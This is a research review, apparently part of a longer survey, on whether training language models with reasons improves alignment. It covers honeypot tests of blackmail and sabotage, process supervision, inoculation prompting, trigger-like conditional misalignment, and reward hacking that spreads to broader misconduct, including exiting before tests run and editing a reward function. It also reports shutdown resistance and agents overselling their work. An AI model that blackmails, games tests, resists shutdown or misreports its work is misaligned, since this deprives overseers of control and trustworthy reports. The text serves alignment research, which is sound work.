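Under this diagnosis, the training was loosely confounded because it consisted of chats, which fit both "behave well" and "behave well in chats". Nobody has shown that Claude learned the second as a proxy goal, so the experiments are direct evidence about conduct out of distribution but only indirect evidence about goal misgeneralization.

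### Good conduct with and without ethical reasoning

Kutasov and colleagues first tried training on scenarios that closely resembled the tests. They sampled responses and kept about 10,000 in which the assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave. Training on these responses reduced Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misconduct on the three tests only from 22% to 15%.

They then sampled new responses with an extra instruction in the prompt. The most effective instruction was for the assistant to be open about its uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. As in deliberative alignment, they deleted the instruction before training. They again kept only the responses that avoided misconduct, but these now discussed ethics and values more. Training on these responses reduced misconduct to about 3%.

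The third dataset was much less like the tests. In its conversations, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, so the assistant has nothing at stake and takes no action. The table compares the results.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the tests, good conduct with ethical reasoning | 29 million | About 3% |
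| More of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice dataset matched the largest set of test-like scenarios while using about one twenty-eighth as much text. In all these datasets, the reasons appear in the answer the user reads, because the researchers had turned off the model's separate chain of thought.

In one randomly chosen example, the user is a cybersecurity architect for a power grid. Staff have to approve any defensive action that could affect more than 10% of the network, and attackers are exploiting the delay. The user asks how far to raise the limit. The assistant declines to name a number, explaining that people who know the grid and are accountable for running it should decide. It suggests allowing immediate automatic action where the effects are small and easy to reverse. It also recommends against giving automation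 more authority until it is clear why an automated response cut power to 47,000 customers in 2019.

To produce such conversations, Claude drafted scenarios based on sections of Anthropic's constitution, which *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes as the final authority on the company's vision for the model. Claude then rewrote the user's message to make it more realistic and wrote a first answer, with instructions to follow the constitution. Finally, it reread the conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better. When the researchers skipped rewriting the user's message, the misconduct rate was 2%, within the margin of error of the full method. The rate was 19% when they skipped the final rewrite of the answer, hardly better than with no additional training.

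### Passing the test without improving elsewhere

Anthropic also runs an automated alignment assessment that covers a wider range of misconduct. Training on scenarios like the honeypots greatly reduced misconduct on the honeypots but did not improve results on an older version of this assessment. The model trained on advice did best in the assessment's overall category for misaligned behaviour.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training close to a test can fix a symptom without fixing the underlying problem. It also makes a low score on the test weaker evidence about conduct elsewhere. In terms of goal misgeneralization, the test-like examples fit the goals "behave well" and "behave well when this kind of bait appears" equally well, but examples of advice about power grids and copyright disputes fit only the first.

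The larger of the two test-like datasets in this comparison appears, from its size, to be the one whose answers included ethical reasoning. If so, training on reasons was not enough to produce broad improvement, and the variety of the situations also mattered.

Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Sonnet 4.5 had trained on the test-like scenarios and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in situations far from its training much more often than Opus 4.5. The two models also differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the controlled comparison. Anthropic reports perfect scores on the blackmail test for every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, but Haiku 4.5 had also trained on those scenarios, so its score is little evidence that teaching reasons helps.

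### Did the reasons make the difference?

The drop from 15% to 3% is the best evidence in *Teaching Claude Why* that reasons matter, because both datasets used the same kind of scenario and excluded misconduct. The number of examples does not explain the drop, since the results were similar when Kutasov and colleagues repeated some of the measurements with 8,000 transcripts in every dataset.

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the answers in the advice dataset and was also the model trained on them, so a more capable teacher does not explain those results either. It wrote the answers with the constitution in view and a chance to revise them. The constitution is an outside signal about what the designers want, so the reasons in the answers count as supplied even though the model wrote them.

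The quality of the answers is harder to rule out as an explanation. Kutasov and colleagues print excerpts from two responses to test-like scenarios, one from each dataset. Both assistants refuse to cheat and give reasons. In the response produced without the extra instruction, the assistant weighs safety against speed and says that sabotage would compromise its integrity. In the response produced with it, the assistant lists its ethical obligations, notes that changing the data would be falsification, and plans to challenge the unfair performance measure through proper channels. The second response has both more ethical reasoning and a better plan. The final rewriting of the advice could also have improved the recommendations and tone as well as the reasons, so the jump from 1% to 19% when that step is left out can't be credited to the reasons alone.

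Another of Anthropic's experiments improved conduct without adding any reasons. The researchers took reinforcement learning tasks in which a user makes a harmful request, then added descriptions of tools and more varied instructions. Although the tools were of no use for the request, misconduct on the honeypots fell somewhat faster during training. This supports the view that the original problem was partly that training covered too narrow a range of situations.

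A better control would keep the recommendation and change only the reason. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* describes this kind of test with small Qwen models. For questions involving animals, GPT-4.1 wrote advice that appealed to animal welfare. It then wrote a second version that gave practical reasons for the same recommendations, such as moving a spider outdoors because it is less messy than killing it. On new questions, models trained on the welfare reasons expressed more concern for animals than models trained on the practical ones.

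This shows that the reason given can determine what a model learns from identical advice. It doesn't show that reasons improve conduct, because the test scored what the models said about animals, and their training answers contained similar statements. Reasons can also strengthen bad behaviour. In the paper's test of the method on self-preservation, training on answers that argued more explicitly for the model's continued operation produced the strongest resistance to shutdown in later conversations.

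Another experiment in the paper is a small case of confounded training. The researchers fine-tuned a model on 150 mathematics problems with boxed final answers, which fit both the rule "box mathematical answers" and the rule "box every answer". In some versions, they put a fixed sentence before each solution. They then asked the model about gifts, food, technical help and other topics outside mathematics.

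| Sentence before each training solution | Answers boxed outside mathematics |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| "I always put my final answer in" a box | 94.5% |
| "This is one question from a larger set of problems." | 62.5% |
| "I always put my full effort into every question" | 44.5% |
| Other neutral sentences | 21.5% to 24.7% |

The sentence about boxes worked best, and it worked equally well when the researchers excluded the boxed answer from the training objective. It states a general policy without explaining the policy's purpose, so it is barely a reason. The trained model may also write the sentence before answering and then follow it. A neutral sentence that never mentioned boxes produced more than half of the improvement, and the researchers can't explain why. Without that control, they would have credited the whole improvement to the sentence's content, and other studies of this kind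 could make the same mistake.

### Stronger reasons and lost abilities

The same paper also tests whether it matters who writes the reasons. GPT-4.1 and the small Qwen model being trained each rewrote the same first answers. Training on GPT-4.1's rewrites instilled both traits more strongly, but it also reduced the Qwen model's accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The model kept more of its accuracy when it trained on its own rewrites.

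One of the models in the midtraining experiments by Li and colleagues had the same problem. The version of Qwen3-32B trained only on Claude's demonstrations scored 46% on GPQA, down from about 70% before training, partly because it often failed to give a final answer.

The researchers also trained Qwen3-32B on the same kind of demonstrations mixed with its own answers to ordinary prompts, which made up about 23% of the examples. Its GPQA score stayed at 69% and its misconduct rate fell from more than 40% of trials to 4%, so the better conduct didn't depend on lost ability. When they instead added the ordinary answers after the demonstrations, the model recovered its ability but most of the misconduct returned.

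### Rewarding good conduct without teaching reasons

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, found that rewarding good conduct alone had broad effects, which suggests that training on reasons is not essential for broad improvement. They replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's reinforcement learning data with difficult conversations from twelve fields, such as health, law and engineering. They rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction, but did not train the model on texts explaining why these traits matter.

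The model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 tests of safety and beneficial behaviour, by 9.1 percentage points on average. Another model, trained only on health conversations, improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health. For example, it avoided reward hacking in 40% of impossible coding tasks, up from 14%.

The researchers also ran a control that *Teaching Claude Why* lacks, using the same conversations but rewarding general helpfulness and instruction following. The control model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the model rewarded for beneficial traits improved significantly on seven. Exposure to the situations was therefore not enough to produce the improvement, which depended on the reward.

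This weakens the claim that a model must learn why good behaviour makes sense, but it doesn't rule out a role for reasons. Some of the rewarded traits, such as being open about uncertainty, encourage explanations, and a model can develop its own reasons during reinforcement learning. The OpenAI and Anthropic experiments used different models and tests, so their results don't show which method works better. The closest comparison would be to train copies of one model on the same conversations, rewarding one copy only for its recommendation and another for both its recommendation and its justification.

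Part of the improvement came with more frequent refusals. The model at least partly refused in 23.9% of answers on the safety tests, compared with 13.2% for the ordinary model, and in everyday chats refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. But among prompts that neither model refused, it scored higher on 19 of 20 tests.

### Documents, stories and later training

Kutasov and colleagues also taught Claude about its constitution before fine-tuning, using synthetic documents such as blog posts and podcast transcripts. They added fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. The stories show how a character reaches a decision, so they supply reasons as well as actions, and none targeted the honeypots. With a large collection of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. These figures cover only the blackmail test, so they aren't comparable with the averages for the advice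 dataset.

In a separate comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The stories showed characters handling criticism, boundaries and difficult conversations in a psychologically healthy way. The researchers are unsure which part of the stories matters. Any stories about kind and ethical AI might have worked just as well, even without the narrated reasons.

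A model could also memorize the constitution without acting on it. Among the experimental models, those that recalled more of it also tended to blackmail less, which is some evidence against pure memorization. But the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, and this gap persisted even in Opus 4.5.

To test whether the gains would last, the researchers prepared four versions of a smaller, Haiku-class model. One received only general fine-tuning. The other three first trained on constitutional documents, then each received a different second stage: general fine-tuning, high-quality examples of harmless behaviour, or answers about the model's values. All four then went through reinforcement learning on tasks that reward harmless behaviour. The versions that were better aligned at the start stayed ahead throughout, both in avoiding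 misconduct and in behaving admirably.

Reinforcement learning for harmlessness is a mild test of whether the effects of training on the documents persist, because it pushes the model in the same direction as the documents. OpenAI's midtraining study used reinforcement learning on unrelated tasks instead, and its result on agent tests was less encouraging. Kutasov and colleagues also do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to hack rewards in tasks that encourage it.

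Even harmless later training can undo some of the improvement. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, two released versions of Qwen3-32B were trained further on their own answers to ordinary questions. The version previously trained only on demonstrations lost up to 88% of its reduction in misconduct, while the version first trained on documents lost up to 39%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the difference is large.

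### Conduct outside the honeypots

A model might also score well because it recognizes a honeypot as a test. In the original experiments, Anthropic found that Claude misbehaved less when it said it was being tested and more when it said the situation was real. Kutasov and colleagues used models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the scenarios. The models therefore can't have read about the scenarios in advance, but they could still find them implausible.

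Jagadeesh and colleagues address this concern better, because 16 of their 53 tests used data from real use of OpenAI's models. Their model improved on 14 of these, by 3.6 percentage points on average. This gain is smaller than the 9.1 points across all the tests, but it is harder to attribute to the model recognizing an artificial scenario.

Other misconduct remained after the work on blackmail. A follow-up on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes simulated deployments in which AI agents altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript and coached a person acting on their behalf. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* described more ordinary failures in current models, such as overselling their work, playing down problems and claiming to have finished when they had not. These were most common on long, difficult tasks whose results a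 program can't easily check.

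## Does rewarding the reasoning, and not only the result, do the same job?

Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on finished answers that already contained the reasons. Developers can instead let a model write its own reasoning and reward that reasoning. This is process supervision, which gives feedback on the reasoning steps, whereas outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result. Grading the steps can rule out some bad ways of reaching a right answer, but it can't distinguish between two goals that call for the same steps.

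### A right answer by a wrong step

Suppose a model has to simplify the fraction 16/64 and writes:

1. The numerator is 16 and the denominator is 64.
2. Both numbers contain a 6, so the 6s cancel.
3. That leaves 1/4.

The answer is right, but step 2 is invalid. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this cancellation as an example of a numerical coincidence. A sound solution would divide both numbers by 16.

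The textbook-style overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the two kinds of reward for a problem *x*, with *T* reasoning steps and a final answer *y*, roughly as

$$R_{\text{out}}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y \text{ is correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\qquad R_{\text{proc}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the grade for step *t*. The outcome reward is 1 whether the model cancels the 6s or divides by 16, so training strengthens whichever method the model used. If a sound step earns 1 and an unsound one −1, process supervision penalizes the cancellation itself.

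Cancelling digits also gives the right answer for 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. A training set of these four fractions would be confounded, because a model could earn every outcome reward by cancelling. It would then simplify 12/24 to 1/4 instead of 1/2. Outcome supervision needs a problem like 12/24 to expose the bad rule, whereas a step grader can reject the rule on the first problem.

### The first comparisons

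In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), the research group Ought argued for grading reasoning on the grounds that it works for tasks such as long-range forecasting, where nobody can check the outcome in time, and gives systems less opportunity to game outcome measures.

Later that year, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, ran the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a language task. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school math problems and counted its wrong final answers. They then had people check the steps of solutions whose final answers were right. The table's last column gives the share of those solutions with at least one wrong step.

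| Training | How the model's answer was chosen | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the final answer | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for the final answer | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
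| Imitation, then reward for steps | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Training on final answers alone with STaR, the self-training method described earlier, produced nearly as many right answers as imitating full human solutions, but more of them came from bad reasoning. In one case, a model was asked how many face masks a man uses in two days. It correctly found that he uses six a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied by two.

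The last column is imprecise because people checked only 200 solutions per model and often disagreed. The 19.8% could be as low as 7.9% if both raters had to find a mistake, or as high as 31.7% if only one did.

A reward model trained only on final answers also learned to judge steps. Its judgments matched people's step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step was easier for the model than calculating the answer. They warn that mathematics may be unusual because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. Manipulating users, by contrast, may well improve an assistant's satisfaction ratings.

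On harder problems from a different dataset, all the models got 60% to 70% wrong, with no clear advantage for either kind of supervision.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) used far more feedback, with about 800,000 human labels for individual steps in 75,000 solutions to competition problems. The process reward model learned to estimate the probability that each step was correct, and a solution's score was the product of these probabilities. A separate model generated many solutions to each test problem, and the highest-scoring solution was correct for 78.2% of problems. On science and mathematics exams too recent to be in the models' training data, selecting solutions with the process reward model gave 72.9% accuracy, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting.

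Much of this advantage probably came from locating mistakes in failed solutions. About 86% of the solutions that people labelled had wrong final answers, and the labels stopped at the first mistake. For a fully correct solution, the two methods gave the same information. A smaller experiment is relevant to solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. In it, Lightman and colleagues trained one reward model on a single grade per solution, based on whether a larger model approved all the steps. It did better than a reward model trained on checks of the final answer, but worse than one trained on grades for each step.

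Both studies measured correctness. Neither could show which goal a model had learned, because neither included a test where the intended goal and a proxy would lead to different answers. Lightman and colleagues also never used the step grades to train the model that wrote the solutions, so their results show that process supervision produces a better judge of solutions, but not that it improves the behaviour of the model writing them.

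### Rubrics and grades written by models

Having people label each reasoning step is expensive, and language models now do much of the grading. They often use a rubric, a list of criteria that a good solution should meet. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a shift from fixed rubrics to ones generated separately for each problem.

Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a rubric for each mathematics problem, then trained a small reward model to score each whole solution against its rubric. Their main target was the "miracle step", where a solution suddenly reaches the right result after invalid reasoning. These steps may come from memorized answers. When the solver had to answer without any reasoning, the right answer was among its 64 most likely guesses for 83% of the miracle-step problems, compared with 63% of problems with other kinds of flawed reasoning.

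Training on rubric scores instead of final answers reduced miracle steps from 175 to 50. With 1,024 attempts at each problem from a 2024 competition, the model solved 62.6% of them with sound reasoning at least once, up from 26.7%. Gemini both wrote the rubrics and judged the reasoning, but human checkers found no sign that it favoured the rubric-trained model. Harmless slips rose from 67 to 118, probably because the solutions were longer.

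A single score for a whole solution still rewards its bad steps along with its good ones. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,000 solutions by a Qwen3 model and found that 18.2% of the steps were wrong in solutions with right answers, while 49.9% were right in solutions with wrong answers. The paper's method has a language model match each rubric item to a step, then rewards or penalizes only that step's text. On a 2025 competition, 46.7% of attempts with this method had a right answer and no wrong steps, compared with 34.5% with whole-solution rubric scores.

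Current methods generally combine step grades with a check of the answer. *VeriGate* (2026) explains that they do this because a trusted check of the answer is hard to game, whereas a learned step grader can be biased or exploited. Where possible, *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a program instead of a learned grader to check whether each step meets a formal specification.

### Perfect answers that taught a model to cheat

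The experiment most relevant to explaining rewards held the outcomes fixed and varied the reasoning behind them. In August 2025, ariana_azarbal and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini simple programming problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. A correct program would fail that test, so to pass it the model had to cheat by writing a special case for that input.

1. They told the model to pass the tests even if this required special cases, and warned that it would otherwise get no reward. It cheated in 28% of its answers.
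2. They sampled ten answers per problem, kept honest ones, and removed any remaining cheats. One of the researchers also read through many of the answers and caught two or three that the automatic judge had missed. This left 146 examples.
3. They deleted the instruction to pass the tests and fine-tuned the model on the honest answers, including the reasoning that came before the code.

The model then cheated significantly more often on new problems of the same kind than it had before training. A control model trained on its honest answers with the instruction left in place cheated less. The final programs in the training data were honest for both models.

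The reasoning in the training examples may explain this result. Half of the examples mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that a test was wrong. In one, the task was to find the smallest of three numbers, but a test gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The model's reasoning mentioned the error and the option of adding a condition to satisfy the test, but the model then wrote the correct function. Training on such an example without the original instruction teaches the model to think about satisfying faulty tests when nobody has asked it to.

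Another possibility is "subliminal" learning, in which a model picks up a trait from text written by a copy of itself, even though readers can't detect the trait in the text. To test this, the researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same examples. Cheating rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had cheated a lot to begin with. But every model cheated more after training without the instruction than after training with it, so subliminal learning can't be the whole explanation.

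The study lacks a control that trains on the programs without the reasoning. If cheating still rose in that control, the visible reasoning would not be the cause. The researchers agree that this test would be valuable. They found the effect only in this task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they say the effect is almost certainly not why leading models hack rewards today.

Alex Turner, who mentored the project, thinks the result supports the view that reward strengthens whatever computation led to it, so *why* a model acted affects what it learns. According to one commenter, training on written reasoning clearly makes similar reasoning more likely, but training on an action may not strengthen the hidden computation that produced it, because the algorithm may find an easier way to produce the same action. The experiment tests only the effect of training on written reasoning.

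Unlike in goal misgeneralization, the training examples here did distinguish honest programs from cheating ones. This makes the result more worrying for training on reasons, because even data that favour the right action can teach the wrong habit through the accompanying reasoning. Checking a model's answers therefore isn't enough to make its self-generated reasons safe to train on.

Kutasov and colleagues used almost the same procedure, deleting an instruction that had encouraged ethical reasoning, and got the opposite effect. Neither experiment separates the effect of the reasoning from the instruction's other effects, but together they suggest that a model can learn from the content of reasons even when the actions are equally good.

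It is less clear whether reasons supplied to the model should avoid mentioning the proxy. "You earned the reward because the function is correct, and passing the faulty test didn't matter" still directs attention to the test. However, the children Siegler studied learned more when they also explained why wrong answers were wrong, which favours mentioning the proxy. Nobody has compared training on reasoning that considers a hack and firmly rejects it with training on reasoning that never mentions one.

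### How an answer was reached and what it was for

Process supervision rewards a model for the steps it took to reach its answer. When every step is sound under more than one goal, approving the steps doesn't identify which goal the answer was meant to serve, whereas an explanation of the reward states that goal directly.

One of the programming problems asked for the number of digits in the sum of two numbers. The model planned to add them, turn the sum into text and count the characters. It also wrote that it would make sure the solution passed all the tests. If the inputs are positive and, unlike in the experiment, all the tests are correct, a step grader should approve the whole solution, whether the model's goal is to write a correct function or to pass the tests. Even a million such approvals would leave the odds between the two goals unchanged, as with the confounded rewards in the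 earlier worked example. A supplied reason such as "you earned the reward because the function works for every pair of positive numbers" would shift the odds.

Process supervision helps when the reasoning steps show that the model relied on the proxy. In the experiment by Mishra and colleagues, where option A was always right in training, a grader could penalize a model that chose A without doing the mathematics. But if the model worked out the right number and added "so the answer is A", every step would be true, even if it had chosen A only because A had always been right.

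Rubrics come closer to supplied reasons because they state in words what deserves credit. But in the methods of Mang and colleagues and Xie and colleagues, the grader reads the rubric and the model being trained receives only numbers. Training the model to predict the relevant rubric item after each answer would make the rubric a supplied reason, if the item named the goal and not just good technique.

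*Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* reaches a similar conclusion about a version of process supervision described by Holden Karnofsky, in which an AI thinks in isolation and proposes a step, and auditors sometimes judge the proposal before anyone carries it out. Training credits only the thinking behind that one step, so the AI gains nothing from harmful actions that happen to produce good results later. The post agrees that this removes one source of danger but calls goal misgeneralization "still a massive problem", because the AI may come to want something that only correlates with good proposals. Karnofsky is more hopeful, and thinks goal misgeneralization is noticeably less likely to cause trouble than rewarding unintended outcomes.

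A common objection is that grading reasoning teaches models to write reasoning that graders will accept. Karnofsky replies that making proposals look better than they are is not the kind of habit that leads to an AI catastrophe, and the post tentatively agrees. A more practical reply is to limit what a model can gain this way. When Xie and colleagues scored whole solutions with rubrics, 48.1% of attempts got stuck in loops of self-correction, which the rubrics rewarded as visible effort. Scoring each step separately, and keeping those scores apart from the reward for the answer, reduced this to 26.5%. Whether a model acts on the reasoning it writes is a separate question.

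### Christiano's proposal

An early idea from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, combines judging an action with stating its purpose. Arbital's *Imitation and justification* illustrates it with the board game Go. A human expert justifies each move, and the AI learns to reproduce both the moves and the justifications. During play, the AI produces a move and a justification, then discards the justification. In one version, an evaluator sees both and tries to tell whether they came from a person or the AI, and the AI is trained to make this as hard as possible.

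A ladder in Go is a zigzag chase that captures stones, and a ladder breaker is a stone that would let them escape. Good players see the breaker and don't start the chase, so a learner could watch many games without finding out what the breaker was for. The learner can get this directly from a justification. Similarly, a CoinRun agent never observes what would happen if it reached the wall without the coin, but it can learn this from a supplied reason.

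The evaluator can also use the justification to judge a complicated move that might be impossible to assess on its own, giving it a low score if the justification doesn't fit any aim a person would claim to have. According to Arbital, the main difficulty is that imitating a person may be harder than solving the task. The AI also discards the justification after producing it, so the procedure doesn't guarantee that the justification influenced the move.

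## What happens when the stated reason is false, or the rewarded behaviour was bad?

Explaining rewards works as intended only if the rewarded behaviour was good and the stated reason is true. But developers sometimes reward a program that cheats on its tests, and annotators sometimes misstate why they preferred an answer. A false reason can teach a model the wrong thing, but when the reward was a mistake, a well-chosen explanation can limit the damage.

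### Accounting for a trait that nobody wants

In October 2025, two research teams published the same method, called inoculation prompting. During training, developers add an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, and they remove the instruction afterwards. The model then shows the trait less often than if it had trained on the same answers without the instruction.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with school mathematics problems in *Inoculation Prompting*. They rewrote the answers in Spanish and in capital letters, kept the mathematics correct, and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on them. The model then used both Spanish and capitals on unrelated chat prompts. They trained another copy on the same answers, but put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before each example. When tested without the instruction, this copy almost never used Spanish, though it often still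 wrote in capitals. When the training instruction was about capitals instead, the model used Spanish and hardly any capitals.

Spanish and capitals always occurred together in training, much like the coin and the wall in CoinRun. The answers were identical for all three copies, so the instruction determined which trait carried over to new situations. The instruction about Spanish also made GPT-4.1 learn capitals less well, but this did not happen in a smaller Qwen model.

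Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change in general. As a simplified example, suppose the model's probability of answering in Spanish is 0.01 without the instruction and 0.9 with it. A training step on a Spanish answer raises the model's internal score for Spanish in proportion to one minus that probability, so the push towards Spanish is 0.99 without the instruction and 0.1 with it. The instruction doesn't make capitals any less surprising, so the push towards capitals stays large.

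Another of their experiments supports this account. The researchers first taught a Qwen model that a character called Bob answers in Spanish. They then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals, with the instruction "You are Bob." This instruction reduced how much the model learned to answer in Spanish about as effectively as one that mentioned Spanish, so an instruction can work through what the model learned earlier. The same procedure with Alice, who answers in capitals, was less effective.

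The method also works on broader traits. Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it lie or give dangerous advice in conversations unrelated to code, which is called emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues found that the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment, while the model still learned to write insecure code. An instruction that described subtle errors in the model's code also worked, but a nearly identical one that left out the errors did not.

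### Naming the proxy

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), whose paper is also called *Inoculation Prompting*, ran a test closer to goal misgeneralization. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned a restaurant's ambience always had a score of 3 or 4, and the others had 0, 1 or 2. The test data reversed this pattern, so a model that relied on ambience would do badly.

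During training, some copies of the model were instructed to give higher scores to reviews about ambience. When tested without that instruction, they did much better than a copy that had never received it. The best wording recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading pattern. Instructions about a different feature, such as food or shoe size, worked much less well.

This result probably differs from the odd-one-out experiments, in which explanations about a feature made agents follow that feature more, because the text entered training differently. The odd-one-out agents had to produce the explanation, so they needed internal features that tracked what it described. The reviewing model only read the instruction, which accounted for the high scores during training and was absent in the test. A sentence like "this review scored highly because it mentions ambience" might therefore reduce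 reliance on ambience if the model reads it before answering, and increase it if the model learns to write it afterwards. Neither study compared these two ways of using an explanation.

Developers must know the proxy to use inoculation, but they can supply a reason that names only the intended goal without knowing the proxy. The wording of an inoculation instruction can also greatly change its effect. In a test of sycophancy, the user's answer was correct in every training example, so the model learned to agree with users even when they were wrong. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced this sycophancy, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" removed much of the benefit. Wichers and colleagues recommend choosing instructions that strongly elicit the unwanted behaviour from the model before it is trained. Across four settings, how strongly an instruction did this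 correlated with its later effectiveness at between 0.57 and 0.90.

### The instruction can become a trigger

An inoculated model may have learned to behave badly only when something in its context resembles the training instruction. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports several cases of this.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner as a favourite composer. When asked its name in the format of those examples, a model trained without inoculation identified itself as Hitler 31% of the time. Most models trained with the inoculation instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" did so in at most 1% of responses. But when the researchers restored the instruction at test time, the rate rose to nearly 100%. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt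 any unexpected characters", often brought the persona back.

In a different experiment, a model learned to write insecure code from examples in which the user always had a legitimate reason for requesting it, such as teaching a security course. Models trained on the same code without such a reason become broadly misaligned. This model showed almost no misalignment on standard questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the questions resembled the teaching requests.

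The reason therefore changed what the model learned from identical code, but it limited the bad behaviour to certain contexts instead of preventing it. The risk is lower when a model trains on its own answers, as it does in reinforcement learning. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on false answers to trivia questions. With the training instruction restored, 11.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if it had written the false answers itself, and 21.6% if another model had written them.

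Developers can also inoculate a model before fine-tuning, as *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) does during midtraining. After fine-tuning on risky advice, one such model had a misalignment rate of 0.21, compared with 0.49 for a model without the intervention. On out-of-distribution questions, the rates were 0.17 and 0.41. Ordinary inoculation prompting did better on questions similar to the training data and about equally well on the others.

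### Reward hacking in production training

These experiments mostly used demonstrations. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied the same problem with rewards in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tests, through synthetic documents or its prompt, then trained it with reinforcement learning in coding environments from Anthropic's production training. One hack ended the program with a success code before the tests could run. The models that learned to hack also became misaligned in evaluations unrelated to coding. Earlier work at Anthropic led by Carson Denison had found a similar progression from rewarded flattery to models editing their own reward function.

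The researchers then varied what the prompt said about hacking. One version asked the model to hack because this would help developers find weaknesses in the training environment. Dubiński and colleagues report that such instructions substantially reduced the spread from hacking to other misconduct. The models still hacked and earned reward for it, but the reward now appeared to be for following a request instead of getting away with cheating.

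This is some of the most direct evidence that the perceived reason for a reward influences what a model learns from it. It fits the experiment by ariana_azarbal and colleagues, where deleting an instruction that had explained the model's interest in passing tests led to more cheating. Jose and Stastny's documents presented hacking as helpful before training began and did not stop the spread, so the instruction may need to be present when the model is rewarded.

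The effect has proved hard to reproduce. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, UK AI Security Institute, March 2026) repeated the study with two Olmo and two GPT-OSS models. All four learned to hack when the prompt described the hacks, but the hacking led to other misconduct unevenly. One Olmo model framed a colleague in 65% of trials of one test but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of general questions. In two of the models, the documents about hacking increased misconduct before any reinforcement learning, which Anthropic had not found.

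Their test of inoculation was also inconclusive. They trained an Olmo model with six versions of the prompt, ranging from a request to hack to a statement that hacking is misaligned. The model learned to hack with all six, and the highest rates of misconduct on two tests came from runs with inoculation prompts. But they ran each version only once, and the training settings may have limited how far misconduct spread in every run. It is still unclear whether the method works as well on open models as it did on Claude.

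### A harmless motive for hacking

A model can also learn to ignore an inoculation prompt. If every training prompt permits hacking, paying attention to the permission earns the model no extra reward, and reinforcement learning may favour hacking whether or not the prompt permits it. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a “spillway” motivation* (2026) therefore proposes giving the model a harmless motive before reinforcement learning starts. A spillway is the channel that lets excess water escape safely from a dam.

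The motive is a desire for a high score on the current task, by whatever criteria the developers have set. If the model hacks during training, the reward should strengthen this desire instead of something more dangerous, such as a desire for power. After training, developers can easily satisfy the desire by telling the model that it will get the maximum score whatever it does. The model should then have no further reason to cheat, and its other motives can guide its behaviour.

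Redwood Research lists several ways this could fail:

- Hacking might become a reflex that fires in certain situations, in which case a guaranteed score would not stop it.
- The desire for score is enough to earn full reward by itself, so it could displace the model's good motives.
- The model might connect its new skills with the pursuit of score and stop making an effort once its score is guaranteed.
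- Explaining the plan could draw the model's attention to its own training and encourage it to resist further changes.

The spillway also has to weaken the existing link between hacking and other misconduct, which Jose and Stastny's documents failed to do.

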